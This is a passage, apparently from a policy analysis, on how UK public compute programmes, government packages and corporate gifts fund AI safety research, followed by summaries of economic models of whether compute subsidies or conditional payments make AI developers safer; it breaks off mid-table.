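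UKRI's much larger *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the machine's yearly capacity. This would cover 160 projects of the smallest permitted size or five of the largest. The six priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology, and did not include AI safety. A safety group might have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which included work on new algorithms and software, but it would have had to present its project as a contribution to science.

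Reviewers assessed a project's fit with these priorities, its ambition, the credibility of its expected results, and whether it offered an important opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR. Applicants had to have used GPUs before and show that further progress depended on more compute. UKRI was therefore testing whether the compute would make additional scientific work possible, whether or not that work concerned safety. The final criterion, ethics and responsible research, is mainly about how a team manages problems raised by its own project, so it gives no obvious advantage to a project that makes other people's AI systems safer.

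Each applicant had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and UKRI rejected anyone who missed the review deadline. It divided applicants into separate pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers and gave computing time to the top tier first, then to the middle tier if any remained. When a tier had more good proposals than the machine could support, UKRI could use a partial lottery. UKRI and the science ministry made the final decision.

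This kind of review is cheap and uses people who know how hard it is to run large experiments, but it may suit safety research less well. Most reviewers presumably came from the six priority fields, and a materials scientist may struggle to tell whether a new way of supervising AI models is promising or just well written up.

UKRI also requires companies to put in their own money. In the open access call, free compute could cover up to 70 per cent of a small company's costs for early industrial research, but only up to 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. If a small company receives £450,000 worth of compute for experimental development, the whole project must cost at least £1m, and the company must find the remaining £550,000 or more. Academic groups don't have to contribute. The rule follows British subsidy law, and it also discourages companies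 from requesting compute for projects they have little confidence in.

UKRI released the hours for its Innovator route in stages. It expected applicants to have completed a Gateway project first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until they showed that their plan would work on the machine. The route favoured projects that would help with the government's five missions: economic growth, the health service, safer streets, equal opportunity and clean energy. AI safety was again not among them, though it arguably matters to several.

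### How safety work gets onto AIRR

AISI doesn't have to compete in any of these calls. In 2025 the government promised AISI a dedicated track on AIRR, as it did for Sovereign AI. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), DSIT expects AISI to use its time to evaluate AI models, attack them to find weaknesses, and study the risks from the most advanced systems. AISI decides how to divide the hours. The commitment doesn't specify how much compute AISI will get, which makes it hard to compare safety's share of AIRR with the rest.

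Safety research has therefore gained access to the machine through AISI, while the open calls have other priorities. AISI gets steady access and does not have to explain the value of its work to reviewers in other fields. Safety researchers elsewhere benefit only if AISI collaborates with them or publishes what it learns. Some people would go further and reserve a share of public compute for all safety research.

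The roadmap's general principles, which include "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", may not help small safety groups either. Anyone can apply, but the government wants to concentrate compute on large programmes with the most credible plans. This makes sense for training a big scientific model, which is useless if it gets only half the hours it needs. But many useful safety experiments are small, and several could run on the compute given to one large programme.

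If the five applicants in the official's pile were all British, they would have fared very differently under these programmes. The government institute could use its dedicated track. The young company could apply to Sovereign AI. Its request for 800,000 hours would be large, but its plan to build a new model would fit the criteria well. Its claim that the model would be easier to control would matter only if it made the company more important to the UK or its research more ambitious.

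The university group and the non-profit laboratory would find it harder to get support. Both fit the aims of the Alignment Project, but it isn't accepting applications. Their requests for 60,000 and 300,000 hours were within the limits of UKRI's open access call, but each would have had to connect its work to one of the six scientific priorities. The large AI company had few options. The Innovator route accepted businesses of any size but offered at most 150,000 hours. That is probably the right result, given how much compute the company already owns.

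The government plans to spend over £1bn to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. This should make AIRR less crowded and might leave room for more safety projects, even if the criteria stay the same. But demand is rising quickly and, judging by the start-ups' 67 million hours, users will probably fill the new capacity soon.

Canada is also building public AI supercomputers. The *Program guide* from ISED, the Canadian industry ministry, lists five aims: to meet researchers' needs, help innovative businesses, strengthen national independence, use Canadian technology, and keep the country competitive. Safety is not among them, but Canada supports safety research separately, partly through the Alignment Project. British researchers and companies can also use some of the EU's AI factories (supercomputing centres for AI) because the UK belongs to EuroHPC.

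### The October 2026 package

In October 2026 the government announced a large package of AI spending before the Budget. Ministers chose to give £120m to AISI and £100m to the new AI Biosecurity Lab directly, rather than through an open competition. HM Treasury expects AISI to use its money for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury's description doesn't mention grants, so the increase may not fund another round of the Alignment Project.

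The new £120m would equal nearly two years of AISI's spending, based on the annual budget of about £66m given in Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. If the government spreads the money over four years, however, the increase will be £30m a year.

AISI's share looks smaller within the package as a whole. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade body, counts more than £700m for AI, with at least £415m of it for security:

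| Security programme | Public money |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab | £165m |
| AISI | £120m |
| National centre for finding computer vulnerabilities | £70m |
| First phase of a national cyber defence system | £60m |

About 70 per cent of the security money is therefore for defence against biological and cyber threats. The biosecurity lab, for example, will use AI to detect and monitor biological dangers. This work can protect people from someone who misuses an AI model, and it will keep some of its value whichever company built the model. It doesn't solve the problem of a model that acts against its operators' wishes. An official who adds up spending on "AI security" could easily overestimate how much of it goes to research on that problem.

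The package also added £60m to Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, for work on health and social care and on the security, assurance and safe adoption of AI. HM Treasury did not divide the sum between these purposes. techUK, which had lobbied for more money for the scheme, gives the figure as £80m. techUK had also asked for a larger AISI budget and welcomed the result, so at least part of the industry sees a public testing body as useful to business.

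### What companies contribute

Companies have started to give public safety programmes amounts comparable to what the government spends on them. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, promised British researchers $250m worth of compute over five years, which they must use to study the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50m a year, or about £37m at the October exchange rate, which is more than the Alignment Project's entire first round.

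The number of experiments the gift will allow depends partly on the price of a GPU-hour. At $2.50, the gift would provide 20 million hours a year, two and a half times the amount in UKRI's open access call. At $5, it would provide 10 million. Nvidia will pay for the time at British data centres run by its commercial partners, but has not yet chosen the providers or agreed terms with them.

Nvidia says that most of the compute will go to the wider community of British safety and security researchers. The rest will support Imperial College London and two laboratories: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. BOLD studies how AI systems can learn, adapt and work with people, while SOFAIR is developing new open-source designs for AI. Both could produce safer systems, but also more capable ones. The announcement contains no selection criteria for the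 wider community and does not identify who will choose the projects. These decisions will largely determine how much safety research the gift supports.

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will also work with the AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying with model credits. If the laboratory receives the full £200m in credits, these and Nvidia's compute will be worth about £386m at face value, compared with £220m of public money for AISI and the laboratory. This comparison overstates the companies' share because of how they value credits and because Nvidia is spreading its contribution over five years. Even so, private firms will supply a good part of the resources available to British safety and biosecurity researchers.

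The UK government's *AI Research Resource* names Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE as partners in AIRR, alongside UKRI and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. The five companies make chips and computers, so they have a commercial interest in the growth of public compute, whatever researchers use it for.

### Can the research stay independent?

A company that pays for research on its own products may prefer projects that are unlikely to embarrass it. It might openly vote against a proposal for this reason. Even if it does nothing, it might still influence the research, because researchers avoid topics that could upset a funder.

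OpenAI's £5.6m was nearly half of the £12m added to the Alignment Project in February 2026. The company denied any influence on selection and, according to Business Today, said the money pays for more of the projects AISI has already checked. The timing partly supports this. First-round applications closed in September 2025, and AISI planned to decide by mid-November, about three months before OpenAI announced its grant. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, administers OpenAI's money, which puts some distance between the company and the researchers.

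The fund's rules are less reassuring, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than AISI may attach different terms to their grants. OpenAI's statement can still be true, since a company need not use this right. But the statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined the fund by its launch in July 2025, so the argument from timing does not apply to them.

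AISI could address much of this worry by publishing which funders scored each project and which paid for it. Researchers could then check whether company-funded projects avoid certain subjects, such as serious faults in the companies' own models. They still would not see proposals that applicants were afraid to submit.

AISI may depend on developers more for access to their models than for money. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget as Mint reports it, and the government could replace it. The priority access to leading AI models that AISI promises its staff is much harder to replace. An institute that offended a developer could lose early access to that developer's models, unless the law or a firm agreement guaranteed that access.

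There is a good case for taking the companies' money despite these risks. Developers benefit from others' safety findings, so it is reasonable for them to share the cost. A pooled fund also protects researchers better than a contract with one company, because a project can survive one backer's disapproval. LawZero and the university teams would probably have had less freedom if each had negotiated its own grant from OpenAI.

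Nvidia's gift raises a more ordinary commercial concern, which is that researchers could improve the safety of Nvidia's products first and that of other companies' systems only if the results carry over. Some of the research will use Nvidia's software for running agents securely, and the compute will come from data centres that buy its chips. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcoming the donation as a help in making future AI safe. The terms are still open, so his ministry can ask for an independent selection panel and for researchers to be free to use other software and publish whatever they find.

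## Does subsidising the more careful developer make AI safer?

An official who gives cheap compute to a young AI company may not make AI safer, even if that company really is more careful than its rivals. The help makes the company a stronger competitor, and if its rivals cut their own precautions to keep up, AI could end up more dangerous than before.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled this problem in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They conclude that a very large subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster unlikely, but that a moderate subsidy to a somewhat more careful developer often does harm.

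### How the model works

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xp, Xs | Compute the developer spends on performance and on safety |
| B, A | How productive the developer is at performance and at safety |
| β, α | How quickly performance and safety improve with more compute |
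| θ | Strength of the safety-performance trade-off |
| r | Price of a unit of compute |
| d | What a disaster costs each developer |

If β is 0.5, a developer must quadruple the compute it uses for performance to double performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer puts more into safety. At θ = 0, a more capable system is just as easy to make safe as a less capable one, and below 0 it is easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a case with little or no trade-off, because few people would buy a car that performs well but isn't safe.

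A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of everyone's performance. With p = 3 against a rival's p = 1, it wins three times out of four. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. With σ as the chance that no disaster happens, a developer can expect to gain:

u = σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xs + Xp)

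That is the expected prize, minus the expected cost of a disaster, minus the bill for compute.

In the model, a developer's safety, s, is its odds of avoiding a disaster. A developer with s = 4 is four times as likely to avoid a disaster as to cause one, so it has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. Jensen and colleagues combine the risk from several developers in two ways. In their main version, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so two developers with s = 4 have a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of avoiding one. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one stays at 80 per cent.

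The main version of the model suits dangers that any advanced system can create, such as helping criminals, while the winner-only version suits a danger that appears only with the first extremely powerful system. An official may worry about both kinds of danger, and some of the policy implications differ between the two versions.

The equations have no neat general solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them by computer. The program starts from a guess, calculates each developer's best choice given what the others chose in the previous round, and repeats this until no developer would gain by changing its choice.

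### Cheaper compute for everyone

Suppose a government makes compute cheaper for the whole industry, and every developer multiplies both its performance compute and its safety compute by k. Performance then rises by a factor of k^β. The extra safety compute multiplies safety by k^α, but the higher performance multiplies it by k^(−θβ). The overall effect is to multiply safety by:

k^(α − θβ)

If α = β = 0.5, performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute. When developers double their compute, safety changes by a factor of 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, if θ = 2, and by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19, if θ = 0.5. It doesn't change if θ = 1. A developer that began with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would end up with a 74 per cent chance if θ = 2 and an 83 per cent chance if θ = 0.5.

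This is the reasoning behind the paper's Claim 1. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes AI safer if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper compute makes it safer if θ is less than α/β. The claim holds for both ways of adding up risk. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the condition, but the algebra and the paper's figure match Claim 1.

Developers also change the share of their compute that they devote to safety, which reduces the effect. Consider two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 2, A = 10 and B = 1. Either can cause a disaster, and a disaster would cause each a loss equal to the value of the prize. Solving the paper's equations for these values (Jensen and colleagues do not report this case) gives a 7.4 per cent chance of disaster. If the price of compute halves for both, they buy 1.9 times as much and raise safety's share of it from 29 to 35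 per cent. Each developer's safety falls by 13 per cent, rather than the 27 per cent it would have fallen with the old shares. The chance of disaster rises to 8.5 per cent.

A general discount on compute could therefore help or harm safety, depending on α, β and θ. The evidence for β is fairly good, because many experiments have found that AI models' performance follows this kind of curve. There is much less evidence for α. Jensen and colleagues cite results on some safety benchmarks, and one finding that "helpful" and "harmless" language models improve in a similar way as they get larger. They have no measurement of θ, though they think a significant trade-off is probably more likely.

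Safety may well respond less to compute than performance does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that extra safety compute helps relatively little when much safety progress needs no dedicated compute, for instance because it depends on people having ideas. Gan makes a similar assumption in his model of the race, where quadrupling safety's share of compute makes safety learning only 1.5 times as fast. A curve like the one Jensen and colleagues use would need an α of about 0.29 to match that. With β at 0.5, cheaper compute would then reduce safety whenever θ was above 0.58. This is a much weaker trade-off than is needed when α and β are equal, where θ must be above 1. Gan chose his numbers for illustration, so they show only how sensitive the answer is to α.

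### A discount for one developer

Public programmes usually choose recipients instead of changing the price of compute for everybody. According to Claim 2, making compute cheap enough for a single developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the funder likes. Competitors become practically unable to compete, so the developer no longer needs to spend much on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

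Smaller discounts can have the opposite effect. Jensen and colleagues hold one developer's price at 1 and gradually lower the other's. Unless θ is low, AI becomes less safe at first. Only as the price approaches zero does safety recover and then rise towards certainty. The same two developers as before, with θ = 2, show how large the discount may have to be:

| Discount for one developer | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Cost of the discount, as a share of the prize |
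|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 57% | 7.8% | 8% |
| 90% | 69% | 7.9% | 57% |
| 97% | 76% | 7.4% | about 160% |
| 99% | 81% | 6.7% | about 390% |

Risk returns to its no-discount level only when the funder pays 97 per cent of the developer's compute bill. By then the discount costs more than the prize is worth. With a 99 per cent discount, the developer buys 44 times as much compute as it did at full price and uses 82 per cent of it for safety, while its rival buys about 38 per cent less than before.

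In this example, a moderate discount raises the chance of a disaster only slightly, by about half a percentage point. Most of the increase comes from the recipient. With half-price compute it builds a more capable system, which is harder to make safe, so its own chance of causing a disaster rises from 3.8 to 4.2 per cent, while the rival's hardly changes.

In other cases, the rival's response matters more. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Jensen warns that a small lead can be especially bad for safety, because developers that are only slightly behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. A developer that is too far behind to catch up has less reason to do so.

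Claim 2 depends on the prize being the same size however capable the winning system is. A real company can earn more from a better product even without serious rivals, so it might use some of its free compute to improve the product further. The chance of disaster might then never get close to zero.

### Helping the leader or the laggard

Developers also differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, which Jensen and colleagues represent with the parameter B. In their illustration of Claim 3, one developer's B is twice the other's, and a subsidised developer pays half the market price for compute.

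If every developer can cause a disaster, which one to subsidise depends on the strength of the trade-off, θ. When the trade-off is weak, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the more productive one widens the gap and pushes the other to cut corners, so it is better to subsidise the less productive one. When the trade-off is strong, both are reluctant to invest in safety, and a close contest makes them more reluctant. It is then better to subsidise the more productive developer, because this takes some of the pressure off it, while the less productive one would have a strong reason to cut corners even with a subsidy.

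If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is the better choice whenever θ is above −1, which it is unless greater performance makes a system much easier to make safe.

But subsidising one developer can be better than subsidising the other and still be worse than subsidising neither. Of the options that Jensen and colleagues compare, subsidising only the more productive developer is best when the trade-off is moderately strong, and subsidising neither is best when it is very strong.

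This advice is awkward for the official because, if the young company is trying to catch up with larger rivals, the model often favours supporting the giant that asked for 500,000 hours instead. The model doesn't account for the drawbacks of doing so. The giant can already afford all the compute it wants, and public money that strengthens the leading company may also make it harder for others to compete or for a government to control that company.

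### Two kinds of careful developer

A developer might be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve or because it thinks a disaster would be terrible. Jensen and colleagues study both cases and get different results for each.

Claim 4 is about developers with different beliefs about safety productivity. In the example, both have a true safety productivity of A = 10. The careful developer knows this, but its rival overestimates A, so it expects a little safety spending to achieve a lot. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is overconfident enough, subsidising the careful developer is always better than subsidising the rival. When their beliefs are more similar, subsidising the overconfident developer can be safer.

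If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the more careful one is not guaranteed to make AI safer, however far apart the developers' beliefs are. This is presumably because an overconfident developer remains dangerous even after it loses the race.

The appendix considers a developer that fears disaster more, meaning that it has a higher d. Under many of the values Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising its less fearful rival makes AI safer than giving the same subsidy to the fearful developer. When every developer can cause a disaster and the trade-off is weak, this is the general rule. With a stronger trade-off, the answer depends on the other numbers. Subsidising the fearful developer does better when some combination of these conditions holds:

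- developers are productive at safety (A is high) or unproductive at performance (B is low);
- safety improves slowly with compute (α is low) or performance improves quickly (β is high);
- the market price of compute is high.

In one of the paper's examples, the fearful developer has twice its rival's d, and subsidising the rival is better at every strength of trade-off shown. When Jensen and colleagues multiply A by ten and halve B, subsidising the fearful developer is better when the trade-off is strong.

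The result follows from how each developer reacts to competition. If the more fearful developer gets the subsidy, the less fearful one readily sacrifices safety for performance to keep up, and the fearful developer may not be able to make up for this by spending more on its own safety. If the less fearful developer gets the subsidy, it has an advantage and feels less pressure to spend on performance. The fearful developer falls behind, but it sacrifices less safety to catch up than the other would, because it has more to lose.

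The choice of recipient makes little difference in the earlier example. If one of the two developers fears disaster twice as much as the other, the chance of disaster is 6.4 per cent with no subsidy. Half-price compute raises it to 6.78 per cent if the more fearful developer receives it, and to 6.74 per cent if the other does. The less fearful developer is therefore a slightly better recipient, as expected from the appendix, but subsidising neither would be better still.

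Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear changes behaviour at all. In its model of a race between states, a shared disaster harms a state equally whether it deploys first or lets its rival go first, so the harm cancels out of the decision. Fear has more effect in the model of Jensen and colleagues because a developer can respond to it by spending more on its own safety.

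An official therefore learns less than it might seem from reading that a company's founders are terrified of AI. Evidence that the founders think safety is difficult would be more useful. The young company's application might even suggest that its founders think safety is easy. It promises a model that will be easier to control, which a company may do either because it has thought hard about the problem or because it believes the problem is easy.

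### How far to trust these results

Jensen and colleagues support Claim 1 with algebra. For the other claims, they solved the model for a chosen set of values and found that each claim held every time. They tried to cover the likely range, but they describe these results as robust observations rather than mathematical proofs. One of these claims could still fail for values they didn't test.

The model also leaves out everything developers buy except compute. If a subsidised developer can't hire enough safety researchers to use its new chips, it might use more of the chips to train its next product.

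The race lasts only one round, so developers cannot slow down in the hope that others will do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more capable company gets ahead of it. If the danger is small, both companies race. If it is large, racing is no longer stable, and the leading company can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies could settle into either pattern.

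In the model, faster safety progress makes restraint more likely. This suggests that a funder could help by paying for safety research that every developer can use, without backing any one of them. Such funding would not be enough by itself, because a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can move.

Gan's results on making safety research more productive are similarly mixed. In his model, raising the yield of safety research by a quarter would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept their old speed. But they respond by putting more compute into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. With larger increases in yield, this response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains, which is encouraging for a funder of open safety research.

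Jensen and colleagues assume that developers know each other's abilities and beliefs, but real companies keep their newest systems secret for a time. Fudenberg and Koh find that longer secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a company can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A secret subsidy might provoke a weaker reaction than a public one, but secrecy could worsen the wider race, and public bodies usually have to announce their grants.

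Nobody can enter or leave the race either. This matters most for the very large subsidy, which in reality might drive competitors out of the market and so leave fewer sources of danger. A generous scheme might also attract new developers. If it attracted enough of them, a helpful subsidy could become harmful, because crowded fields are dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But where developers are waiting to learn from each other's releases, as Choi and colleagues describe, subsidising a careful first mover might provide useful information.

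Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also challenge the idea that helping a careful developer provokes its rivals. They find that adding a cautious public project can improve welfare in some conditions. According to the UChicago Harris article on the research, such a project could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Dziuda, one of the three economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities, but a small public grant cannot limit the number of competitors.

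Gan's model helps explain why economists disagree about how rivals respond. When one developer holds back a little, the others may slow down or speed up, depending on how the prize compares with what each developer would be worth without it. With three developers, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that worth and speed up if it is less. Officials have no reliable way to measure this ratio.

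A race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides a little evidence from human players. Being ahead made players less likely to choose the unsafe move if both players had just played safe, which fits the idea that a lead reduces the pressure to take risks. Players who had just made an unsafe move did not become more cautious when they were ahead. If companies behave the same way, a subsidy might make a careful developer more cautious but not a reckless one, which would weaken the appendix's case for helping the less fearful of the two. However, one exploratory and statistically borderline result is weak support for this conclusion.

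Subsidies look more promising in ordinary markets. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that subsidies increase safety investment when business customers want safer models, but it treats those customers as all alike and leaves out catastrophic risk.

Finally, developers in the model of Jensen and colleagues value safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize or more. The researchers note that a developer that cared purely about safety would respond differently. So would an organisation that isn't in the race. The university group and the non-profit laboratory in the official's pile have no product to rush out, and giving them compute is unlikely to make an AI company feel that it is falling behind. If the two groups publish their findings, they could raise A for all developers.

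### Could a public fund pay for a decisive lead?

The paper's most reassuring result holds only if the subsidy is so large that other developers can hardly compete. Public funds for AI safety are far smaller than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of training one frontier model at about $500m, and reports projections of $1bn to $10bn for the next generation.

| Pool | Value | Share of one $500m training run |
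|---|---|---|
| The official's million GPU-hours, at $2.50 each | $2.5m | 0.5% |
| Alignment Project, whole fund | $36m | 7% |
| Isambard-AI for a full year, at $2.50 a GPU-hour | about $120m | 24% |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | up to $160m | 32% |

Even the largest of these would cover only a third of one current training run, and a developer needs many runs to stay at the frontier. The developer would also need a lead over companies that together plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres this year. A government could spend that much only by treating AI as a national project on the scale of a major defence programme. This would create a company or department with almost no competition, and the government would have to trust it to use that freedom to make AI safer.

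Discounts of the size that does harm in the model are much more common. Some Chinese cities offer compute subsidies close to the half-price discount in the paper's examples, and UKRI's free compute can cover a similar or larger share of a small company's project. But most recipients are far behind the frontier, and halving a small start-up's compute bill barely changes its chance of beating Google.

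For the official, this means that both the fear of provoking a race and the hope of ending one are probably exaggerated. Half a per cent of a training run will not make the young company a threat to anyone. Whether the award makes AI safer will depend mostly on how the company uses the compute hours, which a lower price does little to influence. The company can use them for safety, for performance or for work it would otherwise have paid for itself.

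In his summary, Jensen similarly concludes from the model that simply changing prices does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

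## Is it better to pay for safe conduct than to make compute cheaper?

Paying for safe conduct should usually produce more safety than making compute cheaper, if the funder can tell safe conduct from unsafe. A compute discount is worth the same to a developer whether it uses the chips for safety work or for its next product, while a conditional payment goes only to developers that do the safety work.

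In the single-round race game, at a 55 per cent risk of disaster, a developer earned 0.08 more by playing unsafe than by playing safe if its rival was safe, and 0.3 more if its rival was unsafe. If a funder gives both developers 0.35 a round whatever they do, these gaps stay the same and both still play unsafe. If the funder pays 0.35 only for safe play, each developer earns more by playing safe, whatever its rival does. The funder spends 0.7 a round in both cases.

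Nobody seems to have tested such payments on AI developers, so the case for them comes from models and from experience in other fields.

### Rewards and penalties between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards and penalties to the race with a large prize. Developers reward and penalize each other, and doing so slows their own progress. A developer might slow a rival down by reporting its misconduct, or speed it up by sharing knowledge or staff.

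Safe developers normally move at a speed of 1 and unsafe ones at 1.5. A penaliser always plays safe. After seeing its rival play unsafe, it cuts the rival's speed in later rounds but also loses some of its own. The table shows results calculated from the paper's payoffs for the case where both lose the same amount of speed.

| Speed each developer loses | Unsafe developer's remaining speed | Penalising does better than unsafe play if the chance of disaster is above |
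|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 33% |

In the last row, nobody finishes the race, so the unsafe developer never gets the prize. A severe penalty can therefore work across the whole dilemma region, even if it hurts the penaliser just as much. Unsafe play doesn't disappear, though, because developers that never penalise do as well as penalisers when everyone is safe. As these non-penalisers become more common, unsafe developers can return and beat them.

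Penalties that slow the rival much more than the penaliser cause a different problem. Suppose a penalty cuts the penaliser's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's from 1.5 to 0.5. The penaliser now wins the race, even where the chance of disaster is so low that both would gain from taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, again counting only the developers' own interests.

A rewarder also plays safe, but it speeds up a rival that does the same. Rewarding does better than unsafe play when the chance of disaster is above:

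1 − (1 + g − l)/(3s)

Here g is the speed the reward adds to the rival, l is the speed the rewarder loses, and s is the speed of unsafe play. If g and l are equal, the threshold stays at 78 per cent. If g is 3 and l is 1.5, the threshold falls to 44 per cent.

Rewarders remain rare because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than they do. Rewarders still help safe play spread, since unsafe developers may first copy a rewarder and then become ordinary safe developers. In the dilemma region, penalties reduce unsafe play at least as much as rewards do, unless the rewards are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver.

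The one clear advantage of rewards is that they don't over-regulate. They never slow down unsafe developers, so developers that take risks still win a low-risk race. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, but prefer penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

A public funder isn't in the race, so it doesn't fall behind when it rewards a developer, but its rewards may be too small to matter. Han and colleagues don't study this case, but their payoffs can be adapted to it. If a funder raises every safe developer's speed from 1 to 1.25, which closes half the gap with unsafe developers, the level of risk above which safe play does better falls only from 78 to 72 per cent. If it closes the whole gap, safe play does better at almost any level of risk. The official's million GPU-hours could not make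 a frontier developer 50 per cent faster, but they could make a real difference to a young company, or to a team inside a larger organisation that needs a reason to choose a safety project.

### Voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to penalise unsafe play without discouraging useful risks. In their model, two developers can agree before the race to play safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and joining slightly reduces a developer's payoff. If a developer joins and then plays unsafe, its partner or an outside institution can penalise it by slowing it down. A developer that openly refuses to join faces no penalty.

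In the main version, developers willing to join play unsafe against anyone who refuses, so refusing doesn't give a developer an easy win over a safe rival. Reported safety results are similar when some of these willing developers play safe even against those who refuse.

At low risk, most developers refuse to join a commitment and play unsafe, which is best for them as a group. In the lower part of the dilemma region, most join and penalise those who cheat. At higher risks, most play safe without joining. Commitments therefore avoid over-regulation, and they often reduce unsafe play in the dilemma region more than penalties alone. If penalties are inefficient, however, some developers join and then cheat.

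A grant agreement is much like these commitments. An applicant that dislikes the conditions can turn the money down, and a recipient that breaks them can lose its remaining compute hours. The funder doesn't have to know how risky every developer's work is, because the agreement binds only those who accept it. But the developers that most need restraint may never apply. In the model, a developer that refuses faces rivals that also play unsafe, whereas a large company that ignores a grant scheme faces no such consequence.

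The funder also has to decide which conduct to pay for. Payments for passing safety audits, like the White House Accord, might not slow the race. In Gan's model, developers slow down if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. But real publications come late, leave things out, and help foreign rivals, so a funder should be wary of paying for them based on this result.

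### Audits, fines and subsidies

Safety often depends on more than one company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a provider that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. If the firms are travel agencies, for example, and one agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a trip, that agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such mistakes by collecting more data and training the model further.

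Each firm aims for a certain level of safety and does whatever the provider has left undone. If the target is 100 and the provider contributes 30, each firm adds 70. If a subsidy persuades the provider to contribute 50, each firm adds only 50, and the total is still 100. The firms have saved money, but their products are no safer. A subsidy to the firms would raise the target. If the provider already contributes more than 100, the firms do no safety work, and only a subsidy to the provider helps.

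The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The firms could gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. The firms themselves generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over the others.

A firm's target in the model is proportional to:

(b/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b reflects what avoidable accidents cost the firm, λ is the price of safety work, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as safety work increases. Doubling b through fines raises the target as much as halving λ through a subsidy. If β is 1, either policy raises the target by 41 per cent and cuts avoidable accidents by 29 per cent. The main difference is that the firm pays the fines, while the public pays for the subsidy.

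| Policy | Who pays | When it adds safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits against a minimum standard | Companies pay for the extra safety work, and the public pays to run the audits | When the standard is higher than what companies already do | Firms may stop using the model, or the provider may leave the market |
| Fines for accidents | Companies | When companies can prevent more accidents by doing more safety work | Lower profits may slow the use of AI |
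| Subsidies for safety work | The public, unless the government taxes the companies to recover the cost | When they go to whichever companies determine the final level of safety | They use public money |

The subsidy in the table is already a kind of conditional payment, because it lowers the price of safety work rather than compute in general. The model assumes that a government can tell safety work from other uses of compute and enforce its rules perfectly. Its results apply to everyday errors, not to catastrophes.

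### How a weak condition can backfire

A safety rule can make AI less safe if it is weak and applies to only one of the companies involved. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with an example in which a provider builds a model and a specialist firm adapts it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and their joint revenue equals the final level of safety.

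The table is based on the companies splitting the revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues work through the rule of 0.49 and the last row's double rule, but they let the companies negotiate the split in the 0.49 case. The other figures follow from their formulas.

| Rule | Added by provider | Added by firm | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
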